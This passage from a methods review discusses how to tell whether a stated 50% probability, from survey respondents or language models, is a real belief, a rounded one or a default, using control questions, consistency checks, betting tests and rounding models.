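Any of these tests could fail because a model handles the format badly, so a researcher needs to include some questions with known answers. Surveys of people do this too. *Touching beliefs*, a study of using touchscreens to ask about expectations, asked about a ball with a 2 in 5 chance of being picked and a student with a 1 in 2 chance of being a girl. The average answers were 34.5% and 46.0%. Individual answers for the ball ranged from 0% to 100%, so some respondents couldn't report even a probability they could have worked out. Everyone gave 0% for an event that couldn't happen.

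The table proposes some controls for models.

| Question | Right number | Right reply to the follow-ups | Fault it would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 50 | Equally likely; one number, not a range | Taking an exit when nothing is unclear |
| Will a ball from an urn of 47 red and 53 white balls be red? | 47 | One number | Rounding a figure that the prompt supplies |
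| Will a ball from an urn of 80 red and 20 white balls be red? | 80 | One outcome is clearly more likely | Moving toward the middle without a reason |
| Will one of two parties win an invented country's election? | 50, or none | Not enough known; a wide range | False precision |
| Will one of five parties win an invented country's election? | 20, or none | Not enough known; a wide range | Using 50 to mean "I don't know" |

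The election prompt should make clear that the country is hypothetical, because a model that notices the country isn't real could otherwise fairly reply that the chance is 0%. It could begin, "Suppose that a country called Velmora holds an election", then name the parties and give no other information. With two parties, an answer of 50% is reasonable, and only the follow-up can show whether the model treats it differently from the coin. With five, nothing in the prompt favors any party, so 50% would look like a default number or a non-answer.

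The controls can also correct for an exit that invites its own use. Let *a* be the share of coin and urn questions on which the model replies CANNOT ESTIMATE, and *b* the share for invented elections. If *s* is the share among real questions that drew a 50 without the exit, and π is the share of those 50s that really stood for "I don't know", then

$$s = b\pi + a(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{s-a}{b-a}$$

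With *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.58, π is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. A small error in any of the three shares changes the result more when *a* and *b* are closer together. If they are equal, the exit gives no information about what a 50 meant.

The formula assumes that a model takes the exit at the same rates on real questions as on the controls. That may be wrong, because fair coins and urns are common in training text, and a model may have learned the standard reply to them without being able to tell an even chance from ignorance anywhere else. A harder test would use less familiar controls. For example, the prompt could describe a clinic that assigns each patient to one of two wards by a fair draw, then ask for the probability that the next patient goes to the first ward. The researcher would mix such questions in with the real forecasts, in the same format, and drop any follow-up on which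 the model treats the clinic's draw and the Velmora election alike.

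## Checking a number against other answers and choices

A follow-up question about a "50%" works only if respondents can say what they meant by the number. Another approach is to collect more numbers or choices on the same subject and check whether a single belief could explain them all.

### A range that rules out 50

Gouret did this with interviews from 1999 to 2001 in the Survey of Economic Expectations, a US telephone survey. Interviewers asked people to imagine putting $1,000 into a fund that holds shares in many companies. They asked for the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later, then for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four thresholds. The thresholds depended on the midpoint of the person's range. Someone who said $600 and $1,100 was asked about $500, $900, $1,000 and $1,100.

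Someone who has just given $600 as the lowest value an investment could have can't coherently give 50% to "over $500". Some people may use "lowest" loosely, so Gouret allows up to a 10% chance that the value ends up at or below the stated minimum. Even then, the reply for "over $500" should be at least 90%, so 50% is at least 40 points too low. Gouret classes a reply that far off as uninformative.

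The method can't test a reply when the threshold lies inside the stated range, because any probability could be coherent. The first threshold lay outside the range for 878 of 1,231 people. Of the 236 people who answered 50 to the first threshold, 150 (64%) had given a range that ruled out that answer. The share was 66% among the 979 people whose replies were complete enough for further analysis, and Gouret sums up the result as at least 65%.

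These are minimums, because the other 86 replies of 50 might also have been uninformative. Among people for whom 50 could not be a coherent answer, 17% gave it anyway. If people whose threshold fell inside their range gave uninformative 50s at the same rate, about 60 of those 86 replies would be uninformative, bringing the total to nearly nine in ten of all the 50s.

Answers other than 50 also failed the test. Answers of 50 made up 62% of the uninformative replies in the larger sample and 74% in the smaller one, which Gouret rounds to at most 70%. Most of the rest were multiples of five or ten. Kleinjans and van Soest, by contrast, assume in their model that only a 50 can be a non-answer.

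Some of the failures may have been sensible replies, because Gouret counts a threshold equal to the stated minimum as outside the range. Someone who names $1,000 as the lowest amount may mean that they could just get their money back, and could then consistently give a 50% chance of "over $1,000". In the smaller sample from the first round of interviews, 74% of the uninformative replies were about that threshold. But the Health and Retirement Study got a similar result with a different method. When its interviewers asked people in 2008 what they meant by a 50% chance that shares would rise, 62% said they were unsure.

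### The same test for a model

A version for models, proposed here, would use two prompts in separate conversations:

> What are the lowest and highest values that [quantity] could plausibly take on [date]?

> What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that [quantity] will be above [threshold] on [date]?

The researcher would ask the second question several times, each in a new conversation, with thresholds well below, inside and well above the range. Suppose a model says a town will get between 30 and 90 millimetres of rain next June. The table gives invented replies for three kinds of model.

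| Threshold | Reports its belief | Moves its belief halfway to 50 | Writes 50 by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 15 mm | 98 | 74 | 50 |
| Over 50 mm | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Over 70 mm | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Over 120 mm | 2 | 26 | 50 |

The thresholds inside the range are not very informative, since 50 or 55 would be a reasonable reply to "over 50 mm". The outer thresholds separate the models. They also distinguish hedging from a default number, because hedged replies still fall as the threshold rises.

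The researcher could then repeat the test in a single conversation, so that the model's range is in its context when it gives the probability. If the model gives "over 15 mm" a probability of 50% only when the range is absent, it can apply the range but doesn't use the same information when asked for a probability alone.

### Why a flat 50 passes most checks

A yes/no event has no range of values, so Gouret's method doesn't apply to it. The usual check is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A model that writes 50 for everything passes this check, because 50 and 50 make 100.

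In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test forecasts against ten such rules. They point out that always answering 50% satisfies the rules for opposites, rewordings and expected evidence. It satisfies seven of the ten in total. The table shows six of the rules.

| Rule | Every reply is 0.5 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
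| P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.5 ≠ 1 | Fail |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.25 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |

Questions with more than two possible outcomes are a simple way to detect a model that answers 50% by default. If exactly one of three candidates will win and a model gives each a 50% chance, its probabilities add up to 150% instead of 100%. Someone could exploit this by selling the model a 50-cent ticket for each candidate, which pays $1 if that candidate wins. The seller would collect $1.50 and pay out $1, whoever wins.

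Three outcomes aren't enough to rule out a rounded belief, though. If a model's belief is one in three for each candidate and it rounds to the nearest multiple of 50, it will also write 50 three times. Five outcomes are enough, because only beliefs of 25% or more round up to 50, and five exclusive outcomes can't all have a chance that high.

Nested deadlines offer another test. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a company will launch a product by March, by June and by December. These answers are consistent, because a later deadline only has to be at least as likely as an earlier one. But they imply that the launch has no chance of happening between March and December. The researcher can ask for the probability that the launch will happen after March but by December. If the model answers 50% again, it has given 50% to each of two separate periods and 50% to both together, which is the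 failure in the fifth row of the table.

### What consistency studies of forecasters found

Paleka and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024. They counted a failure when a set of forecasts was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the tests that paired an event with its opposite, so it cannot have been answering 50% every time. It also failed 60% of the tests that split "A or B" into two parts and 41% of those that multiplied conditional probabilities.

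The rule for conditional probabilities also predicted accuracy better than the rule for opposites. Across the forecasters, inconsistency on the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for questions based on news articles. For opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. These results come from only a few models, so the exact values are uncertain.

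Yuan and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related versions of each question they asked it. Some were opposites, some divided the possibilities into three or more outcomes, and some formed chains, such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The table compares GPT-5.1's errors with those of an imaginary forecaster that always answers 50.

| Set of questions | Measure | GPT-5.1 | Always 50 |
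| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite | Squared error of the total | 0.047 | 0 |
| Three or more exclusive outcomes | Squared error of the total | 0.224 | At least 0.25 |
| Chains of nested events | Average excess of the narrower event over the broader | 0.019 | 0 |

The always-50 forecaster does better than GPT-5.1 on two of the three measures, even though its answers use no information about the questions. GPT-5.1's error for three or more outcomes corresponds to totals that typically miss 100% by about 47 percentage points. Answering 50 for each of three outcomes would produce a similar error, but GPT-5.1's errors on opposites show that it didn't always answer 50.

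Some of this inconsistency was random, since averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 reduced the errors in the totals by 42%. If the random errors were independent between runs, averaging ten would remove about nine tenths of their contribution to the squared error, so roughly half of the inconsistency probably recurred in every run.

Making the forecasts consistent didn't always make them more accurate. One method that Yuan and colleagues compared, which used a language model without extra training, removed every inconsistency but worsened the Brier score by 4%. Another, which moved each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set, improved the score by 3%.

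A very high total doesn't always mean that a model is incoherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system used to forecast which kind of AI start-up would have the largest US stock-market launch in 2026. Four components each estimated the chance for one category, and the estimates added up to 250%. No component had the information that the others' categories covered the remaining possibilities, so the total is a fault of the system rather than a contradiction within one component.

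### Alternatives that the model suggests itself

Open questions don't come with a complete list of possible answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) has the model write its own alternatives. A model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that it was 1990.

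Their method asks for the model's confidence in its answer and in each alternative separately. It then divides the confidence in the answer, *c*₀, by the total:

$$c_0' = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i c_i\right)}$$

Here *c_i* is the confidence in alternative *i*. If the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985, the total is 150%, and its confidence in 1980 falls to 40%. The maximum in the formula leaves the confidence unchanged when the total is below 100%, since the list may not include the correct answer. Another model checks how far the alternatives contradict the answer and overlap with one another, and the method gives less weight to alternatives that don't contradict the answer or that repeat each other.

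The complete method averages this adjusted confidence with the agreement among repeated answers. On two sets of factual questions, its expected calibration error was on average 0.077 and 0.092 lower than that of the best competing method. In the tests on Qwen3-8B, the confidence was the probability of the token "Yes" when the model judged a claim, not a percentage it wrote. These results therefore don't show how well the method works on a model that writes only a few round numbers.

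If a model writes 50 by default, the adjusted number depends on how many alternatives are listed. An answer and four alternatives at 50% each total 250%, so the answer is adjusted to 20%. With nine alternatives, it is adjusted to 10%. With only one, the total is already 100%, so the answer stays at 50%. A researcher looking for default numbers should therefore keep the original replies as well as the adjusted number.

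Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that a model's total confidence across candidate answers exceeds 100% partly because a model that knows little about a subject finds a claim more believable once it is mentioned. They call this suggestibility. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence in ten candidate answers was higher on average when its own answer was wrong. Suggestibility can be reasonable, since a person asked about an actor they had never heard of might also take a mention of 1980 as a hint.

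### How far new evidence moves the number

New evidence shifts a weakly supported 50% further than a firm one, as in Li and colleagues' coin example. Their observer began with no view about the coin's bias, but a Beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, can also describe a firmer starting belief. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{a+h}{a+b+n}$$

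Beta(1,1) is that observer's starting belief, and Beta(50,50) is the starting belief of someone who already has good reason to think the coin is close to fair. Both begin at 0.50. The table compares them with a model that always writes 50.

| | Before any tosses | After 3 heads in 3 tosses | After 30 heads in 30 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.50 | 0.515 | 0.62 |
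| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Three heads are enough to distinguish the weak belief from the firm one, but not the firm belief from a default, because a model that writes multiples of five would round 0.515 to 50%. That second distinction needs evidence strong enough to change the rounded answer, such as thirty heads.

A researcher can work backwards from a reply to the strength of the original belief. If a model starts at 0.5 and moves to *r* after three heads, then

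$$a+b = \frac{3(1-r)}{r-0.5}$$

A reply of 0.80 gives a strength of 2, while 0.60 gives 12. But if the model rounds to the nearest 0.05, a reply of 0.60 could stand for anything from 0.575 to 0.625, which means a strength anywhere from 17 down to 9. Li and colleagues' coin experiments showed that the strength a researcher infers also depends on whether the model reads the tosses one by one or as totals.

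For real events, no formula shows how far a forecast should move. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used human forecasters as the standard. The study took 1,613 pairs of questions and news items from the forecasting website Metaculus, and asked small open models for a forecast before and after reading the news. The models' forecasts often moved in the same direction as the human ones, but by much less, and agreement on direction was still low overall.

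The comparison may be unfair to the models. The human forecast could reflect everything that happened between the day the question appeared and the day of the news item, but the models received only that item. The models also rated likelihood from 1 to 10, so a rating couldn't show a small change. The result is better evidence that these models reacted weakly than that they wrote a fixed number.

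One test, proposed here, would check whether a stated 50% is a real forecast or a default by adding one of three short reports to the same question. If the question is whether a bill will pass, the reports could be that a committee approved it, that the committee rejected it, or that the parliament's library reopened. A real forecast should rise after the approval, fall after the rejection and stay the same after the library news, while a default would stay at 50% each time. The researcher should also try the reports on bills that the model first gave a 30% or 70% chance. If those forecasts don't change either, the model may not be using the reports, whether or not its first number was a real forecast.

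### Answering, passing and asking for help

Choices can reveal a probability too. Ghosh and colleagues' models could gain one point by answering correctly, or pass for no points. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

When the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. A model that really believes its stated 50% should therefore answer when the penalty is half a point and pass when it is two points. If it answers even when the penalty is four points, which makes sense only above 80% confidence, its choices don't fit the number it stated.

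In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models such choices, with penalties of up to 100 points. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much as the penalty grew. The table shows results for four models on a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of ten points or more. The mismatch is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold, or zero when the choice fits the stated confidence.

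| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Average mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | 37 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | 16 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 8 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | 6 points |

Heaping makes the third column hard to interpret. At a penalty of ten points, the threshold is 90.9%, so a model that always answers fails every time if it habitually writes 90 but passes every time if it habitually writes 95. Heaping may partly explain GPT-4.1 mini's low score, since its average mismatch was only 6 points. GPT-5 nano's numbers and choices were much further apart.

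The models may answer in these cases because they have a strong habit of answering or don't treat the points as real stakes. Wang and colleagues raise another possibility, that a model's internal confidence is higher than the number it writes, but this is less likely. With a penalty of 100 points, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, which would be extreme overconfidence on such hard questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

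In other experiments, models passed quite often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o and three other models on 1,000 four-option questions, then added the option to pass. GPT-4o passed on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its token probabilities had shown low confidence. Stated confidence also helped predict when each of the four models would pass, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities.

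The prompts may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The prompt in the causal study included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". Models may respond more to cautious wording than to a scoring rule.

The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal state to test whether confidence causes the choice. Pushing the state toward low confidence made the model pass on 66.5% of questions, and pushing it toward high confidence lowered this to 7.0%. This evidence is less direct than it seems, because the researchers found the direction by comparing cases by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of passing. Pushing the state in that direction might therefore make the model less likely to pass without changing its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

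In another part of the study, the models were told to ask an all-knowing "oracle" for help whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o asked more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold accurately. When its confidence based on token probabilities was 80%, it was equally likely to ask or answer at a threshold of 46%, rather than 80%. A model's choices can therefore change with its confidence and still be a poor measure of its exact level.

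A researcher could instead vary the penalty for asking for help. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and asking for help guarantees a right answer but carries a penalty of 0.3 points. Asking is better whenever the chance of being right without help is below 70%. A model that states 50% confidence should ask at that penalty, and should stop asking once the penalty exceeds half a point.

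### Offering a bet

A bet can test a forecast when there is no answer to withhold. In a version proposed here, the model chooses between two tickets that pay the same prize:

> Ticket A pays 100 points if [event] happens. Ticket B pays 100 points if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls is red. The urn contains [number] red balls. Which ticket do you choose?

The researcher varies the number of red balls in separate conversations. A model with a real belief of 50% should prefer the ticket on the event when the urn has 40 red balls and the ticket on the urn when it has 60. If the model wrote 50% but prefers the event ticket even against 75 red balls, its choices imply a more definite estimate, which would suggest that the 50% was evasive or a default. Because both tickets offer the same prize, the comparison doesn't depend on how much the model values the points, as long as it prefers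 winning to losing.

The bet can also reveal an imprecise belief. The researcher asks the model to choose between a bet on the urn with 51 red balls and a bet on the event, and then between the same urn and the event's opposite. A model with a precise belief of 50% should choose the urn both times, because 51% is the better chance. With 45 red balls, it should reject the urn both times. A model that still chooses the urn both times isn't acting on any single probability, since the event or its opposite must have a chance of at least 50%. It may be avoiding vague odds, as many people do.

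Before trusting any of these choices, the researcher should replace the event with a second urn whose contents are known. A model that chooses an urn with 60 red balls over one with 80 isn't following the rules of the bet.

### One total, several causes

If a model gives each of five candidates a 50% chance of winning the same election, its replies don't reflect a single belief. But the total of 250% doesn't show why. The model may have written 50 by default, avoided predicting a winner, or taken each candidate's name as a hint. It may also have a vague belief that each candidate's chance is between 10% and 50%, and report the top of the range every time. Those ranges are compatible, even though the reported numbers add up to 250%.

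Averaging repeated replies reduces only random error. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), a review of ways to study these models, describes an experiment in which GPT-4's probabilities for related events systematically broke the rules of probability.

The probabilities a model states also depend on the form of the question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which returns probabilities for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. When three separate yes/no questions covered all the possibilities, their probabilities added up to 14 percentage points too much on average. For the same option, the yes/no and multiple-choice probabilities differed by 9 points. The study also cites an audit in which rewording a question changed the probabilities as much as asking about the opposite did. A researcher should therefore reword each question without changing its meaning,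 and treat only discrepancies larger than those caused by rewording as evidence of incoherence.

The researcher can also ask about all five candidates in one prompt and require the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose the model replies 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5. If the candidates it gives higher numbers win more often across many elections, it had useful information that its separate answers of 50 didn't reflect. If it gives every candidate 20 in every election, its numbers now add up, but it has only replaced a default of 50 with a default of 20.

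## Inferring rounding from a record of answers

A person's answers to other questions can help show what their "50%" means. Someone who puts the chance of losing their job at 35% and the chance of living to 75 at 65% seems to make fairly fine distinctions, so their 50% for a third event probably means something close to 50%. Someone who only says 0, 50 or 100 may say 50% for almost any middling belief. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using each person's pattern of answers in this way.

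Manski and Molinari applied the idea to the 2006 round of the Health and Retirement Study (HRS). Ying (2017), in a replication also called *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, reports how people answered each question. On the chance of an economic depression within ten years, 24% of people said 50, 40% gave another multiple of ten between 10 and 90, and 14% gave a number ending in 5. Only 0.4% gave any other number between 5 and 95. The answer 50 was more common than all ten numbers ending in 5 combined, whereas it should be about as common as 45 or 55 if everyone rounded to the nearest five. Manski and Molinari concluded from such patterns that people who say 50 often round to the nearest 50, while many who say 40 or 60 round to the nearest ten.

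### Turning an answer into a range

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended the method to seven rounds of the HRS between 2002 and 2014, which gave them an average of 107 answers per person. The method has two stages:

1. **Classify the person.** Find how finely the person rounds in the tails of the scale (0–24 and 76–100) and in the centre (25–75). Do this separately for questions about health, personal finances and the economy.
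2. **Replace each answer with a range.** If the person rounds to the nearest multiple of *r*, the range extends *r*/2 on either side of the answer.

For example, suppose someone answers four questions about their finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The 5 and 85 show rounding to the nearest five in the tails, and the 30 and 60 show rounding to the nearest ten in the centre. So 85 becomes the range 82.5–87.5, and 60 becomes 55–65.

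The table shows how the same answer of 50 can have very different ranges.

| The person's other answers in the centre | Rounds to the nearest | A 50 stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (elsewhere, only 0 and 100) | 50 | 25–75 |
| 25, 75 | 25 | 37.5–62.5 |
| 30, 60 | 10 | 45–55 |
| 35, 65 | 5 | 47.5–52.5 |

The range is ten times as wide for the person who uses only 0, 50 and 100 as for the one who uses multiples of five.

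Ranges also prevent some false comparisons. Suppose two people who round to the nearest 25 believe their chances of living past 75 are 37% and 38%. They will answer 25 and 50, which look far apart. Two others who round the same way but believe 40% and 60% will both answer 50. An economist who took these numbers literally could badly misjudge how life expectancy affects people's working hours.

One unusually fine answer isn't enough to put a person in a finer class. The method requires two, either both on the same subject or one on that subject and another at least as fine on a different subject. Giustinelli and colleagues are cautious because a range that is too narrow may leave out the person's belief, while one that is too wide loses detail but still contains it.

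About half of the respondents gave finer answers in the tails than in the centre, and only about 5% did the opposite. The share giving finer answers in the tails was 61% for personal finances, 45% for health and 40% for the economy. This makes sense, since adding one percentage point doubles a 1% risk but hardly changes a 50% risk.

The method assumes that people's rounding habits are stable. To check this, Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories, from no answers at all to at least one answer between 6 and 94 that wasn't a multiple of five. From one survey round to the next, 41% to 44% of people stayed in the same category, which the researchers call remarkable. But most people belonged to just two categories, so about 30% would have matched by chance, given the reported shares. One unusually fine answer can also move a person to another category, so the underlying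 habits may be steadier than these figures suggest. The journal version, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), uses answers from the 2016 round to validate the method.

A bigger limitation is that the method treats every number as a report of a belief. Someone who normally uses multiples of five may say 50 when they have no idea, and the method will assign that non-answer the narrow range 47.5–52.5.

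### Separating rounding from "no idea"

Kleinjans and van Soest model the answers of about 14,600 people, whom the Health and Retirement Study (HRS) asked the same questions up to seven times over 12 years. In their model, a person may decline to answer, say "50/50" in a way unrelated to any belief, or round an estimate to the nearest multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

Let *h* be the probability of a pure "50/50", *e* the probability of giving an estimate, and *ρ_r* the probability of rounding an estimate to the nearest multiple of *r*. If *B* is the person's underlying belief, the probability of an answer of 50 is

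$$P(50) = h + e \sum_{r \in \{1,5,10,25,50\}} \rho_r \, P\!\left(50 - \tfrac{r}{2} < B < 50 + \tfrac{r}{2}\right)$$

The formula for 35 has no *h*, and its sum includes only *r* = 1 and *r* = 5, because 35 isn't a multiple of 10, 25 or 50. Kleinjans and van Soest predict *B* from characteristics such as age, health and education, allowing for lasting differences between people and for random variation. They assume *B* follows a bell curve, and they count values below 0 as 0 and values above 100 as 100. They then look for the values of all these quantities that make the actual answers most probable.

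The model can distinguish pure "50/50" answers from rounded ones because rounding to multiples of 50 produces extra 0s and 100s as well as extra 50s, while pure "50/50" answers add only 50s. The table shows this for 1,000 invented people whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| | Answers of 0 | Answers of 50 | Answers of 100 | Each other multiple of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone rounds to the nearest 10 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
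| 200 people round to the nearest 50 instead | 90 | 180 | 90 | 80 |
| 100 people say "50/50" instead | 45 | 190 | 45 | 90 |

The last two groups give almost the same number of 50s, but the group with coarse rounding gives twice as many 0s and 100s. The model therefore uses the 0s and 100s to estimate how many people round to multiples of 50, and counts any 50s that this rounding doesn't explain as "50/50" answers.

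The next table applies this to the four real questions. The shares of 0s and 100s come from Giustinelli and colleagues' broader sample, and the last column shows the estimated share of all 50s that are "50/50" answers.

| Chance of | Answers of 50 | Answers of 0 or 100 | Estimated pure "50/50" answers | Pure share of the 50s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health problems that limit work | 31.8% | 15.3% | 22.1% | 70% |
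| Working full-time past 62 | 14.7% | 33.3% | 4.5% | 31% |
| Receiving an inheritance | 3.9% | 75.5% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Leaving at least $10,000 | 6.7% | 51.8% | 0.05% | 1% |

Rounding explains most of the 50s for every question except health. Kleinjans and van Soest say it explains "almost all" of them for the other three questions, but this is too strong for the question about working past 62. In a simpler version of their model, without personal characteristics, about 42% of the 50s on that question are not due to rounding.

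The health result depends on the model's assumption that, apart from lasting differences between people, how coarsely someone rounds is unrelated to what they believe on that occasion. If people instead rounded to the nearest 50 mainly when their belief was already near the middle, they would give many 50s and few 0s or 100s, and the model would wrongly count their answers as pure "50/50".

Two other results support the idea that these answers are a form of non-response. People who tended not to reply to the health question also tended to say "50/50" when they did reply (a correlation of 0.48). People with a college degree were about 8 percentage points less likely to give a pure "50/50" than otherwise similar people who had only finished high school.

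### Why other studies find more uninformative 50s

Gouret's estimate that at least 65% of 50s about an investment fund were uninformative seems to contradict these results. One reason for the difference is that people often know whether they have anything to leave to their children, but few have a firm view of next year's share prices. When the HRS asked about the chance that the stock market would rise, 33.5% said 50 and only 9.0% said 0 or 100, much like the pattern for health. Kleinjans and van Soest added a stock market question and one about living to 75 for the published version of their study, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* (2014). In its summary, they write more cautiously that focal answers of 50 "matter for some of the probabilities".

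The studies also count different things. Kleinjans and van Soest count a 50 as a rounded belief even when it stands for anything from 25 to 75, though such an answer conveys very little. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016), a later study of other questions, found that a majority of 50s were grossly rounded. Rounding could therefore explain most of the 50s in a survey, and most of those 50s could still be nearly useless.

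The studies' assumptions also affect their estimates. Gouret compared each person's 50 with a range that the same person had given. Kleinjans and van Soest worked from how common each number was, and their model doesn't allow for people who answer 0 or 100 without thinking. If some people do, the model may count those answers as evidence of rounding to multiples of 50. It would then overestimate how many 50s are rounded and underestimate how many are pure.

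The distinction hardly matters for some purposes. The 2014 version found that allowing for rounding, non-response and "50/50" answers had little effect on the estimated distribution of people's real beliefs. But that result is about the whole distribution, and the distinction can still matter when interpreting a single answer of 50.

### The reasons people give for rounding

A record of answers can show that someone rounds, but not why. In *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) asked people why they round, using a July 2024 survey by Germany's central bank. Households in the survey divided 100% among possible ranges for the next year's inflation. Of 2,972 households, 92% used only multiples of five, and 71% only multiples of ten.

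The survey then told households that they appeared to have rounded and asked for the main reason. Among the 2,174 that answered, the most common replies were:

- the rounded numbers were their actual expectations (41.1%)
- they wanted to simplify their answer (24.1%)
- they were uncertain about their answer (14.2%)
- they wanted to save time (6.6%)

More than 14% may have been uncertain, because each household could choose only one reason, and someone with a vague belief of "about 30%" could fairly call 30% their actual expectation. Dovern and Glas also warn that people may not know why they rounded, or may want to justify their numbers afterwards. The format may also have encouraged rounding, because it is easier to make round numbers add up to 100.

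The households' inflation forecasts allow a partial check on these explanations. Households that spread their probabilities over a wider range of inflation rates, a measure of uncertainty, tended to round more. But households that named uncertainty as their reason did not have a wider spread than the others. Those that said they were unfamiliar with probability had a wider spread than average, and those that said they had given their actual expectations had a narrower one.

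So neither self-reported reasons nor rounding by itself reliably identifies people with vague beliefs. Dovern and Glas cite a laboratory experiment in which uncertainty caused people to round more, but also a study of professional forecasters in which those who rounded were less uncertain.

Some households took part in two surveys a month apart. About 90% of them gave the same share of answers in multiples of five both times, although only about 20% had exactly the same spread. If 92% of households use only multiples of five, about 85% would match by chance, so the 90% figure may be only weak evidence of stable rounding habits.

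### A mixture for language models

Kleinjans and van Soest's model could be adapted to a language model's replies by allowing the default number to be anywhere on the scale, since 90, 95 and 100 are more likely defaults than 50 when language models rate their answers. No study has tested this version.

If any number can be a default, however, a researcher can explain every record by calling all the replies defaults. Kleinjans and van Soest avoid this by allowing non-answers only at 50. For a language model, the researcher needs a separate estimate of the model's confidence on each question, which could come from agreement among repeated answers or from a probe of the model's internal state. The stated numbers should rise and fall with this estimate if they are rounded beliefs, but not if they are defaults.

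Let *m_i* be the separate estimate for question *i*, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's internal estimate then follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* and mean

$$\mu_i = 50 + \beta\,(m_i - 50) + s$$

A positive *s* raises all the estimates, as general overconfidence would. A *β* below 1 pulls them toward the middle, which could indicate hedging. But random error in *m_i* also lowers *β*, so the researcher should check whether *β* stays below 1 when *m_i* is calculated from more repeated answers.

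If *δ_a* is the probability that the model writes *a* by default and *ν* the probability that it takes an exit such as CANNOT ESTIMATE, the probability of replying *a* to question *i* is

$$P_i(a) = \delta_a + \Big(1 - \nu - \sum_d \delta_d\Big) \sum_{r \,\mid\, a} \rho_r \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{a + r/2 - \mu_i}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a - r/2 - \mu_i}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and the second sum covers only the rounding steps *r* that divide *a* exactly. For a reply of 0 the lower limit drops out, and for 100 the upper limit does, so that estimates beyond the ends of the scale still count. If the model takes the exit on *n*₀ questions and writes *a_i* on each of the others, the likelihood of the whole record is

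$$L = \nu^{\,n_0} \prod_{i\ \text{answered}} P_i(a_i)$$

For example, suppose a model never takes the exit and *σ* is 5. The model writes 90 by default 30% of the time, rounds to the nearest five 35% of the time, and rounds to the nearest ten the other 35%. The table shows what a reply of 90 would mean on two questions.

| | Internal estimate around 88 | Internal estimate around 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
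| Probability of 90 by default | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of 90 by rounding | 0.35 | Almost 0 |
| Chance that a 90 is a default | 46% | Almost 100% |

The written reply is the same on both questions, but on the second it almost certainly has nothing to do with the model's estimate. This conclusion depends on how accurate *m_i* is. If agreement among repeated answers misses some of the information the model has, a 90 that reflects the model's estimate will look like a default. A researcher should therefore repeat the analysis with a different kind of separate estimate.

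Language models also offer an advantage over people, who give only one reply to each question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* uses a prompt for which researchers read the probability of every possible reply from 0% to 100%. If *q_i*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives to the reply *a*, the researcher can fit the mixture by maximising

$$\sum_i \sum_{a=0}^{100} q_i(a) \log P_i(a)$$

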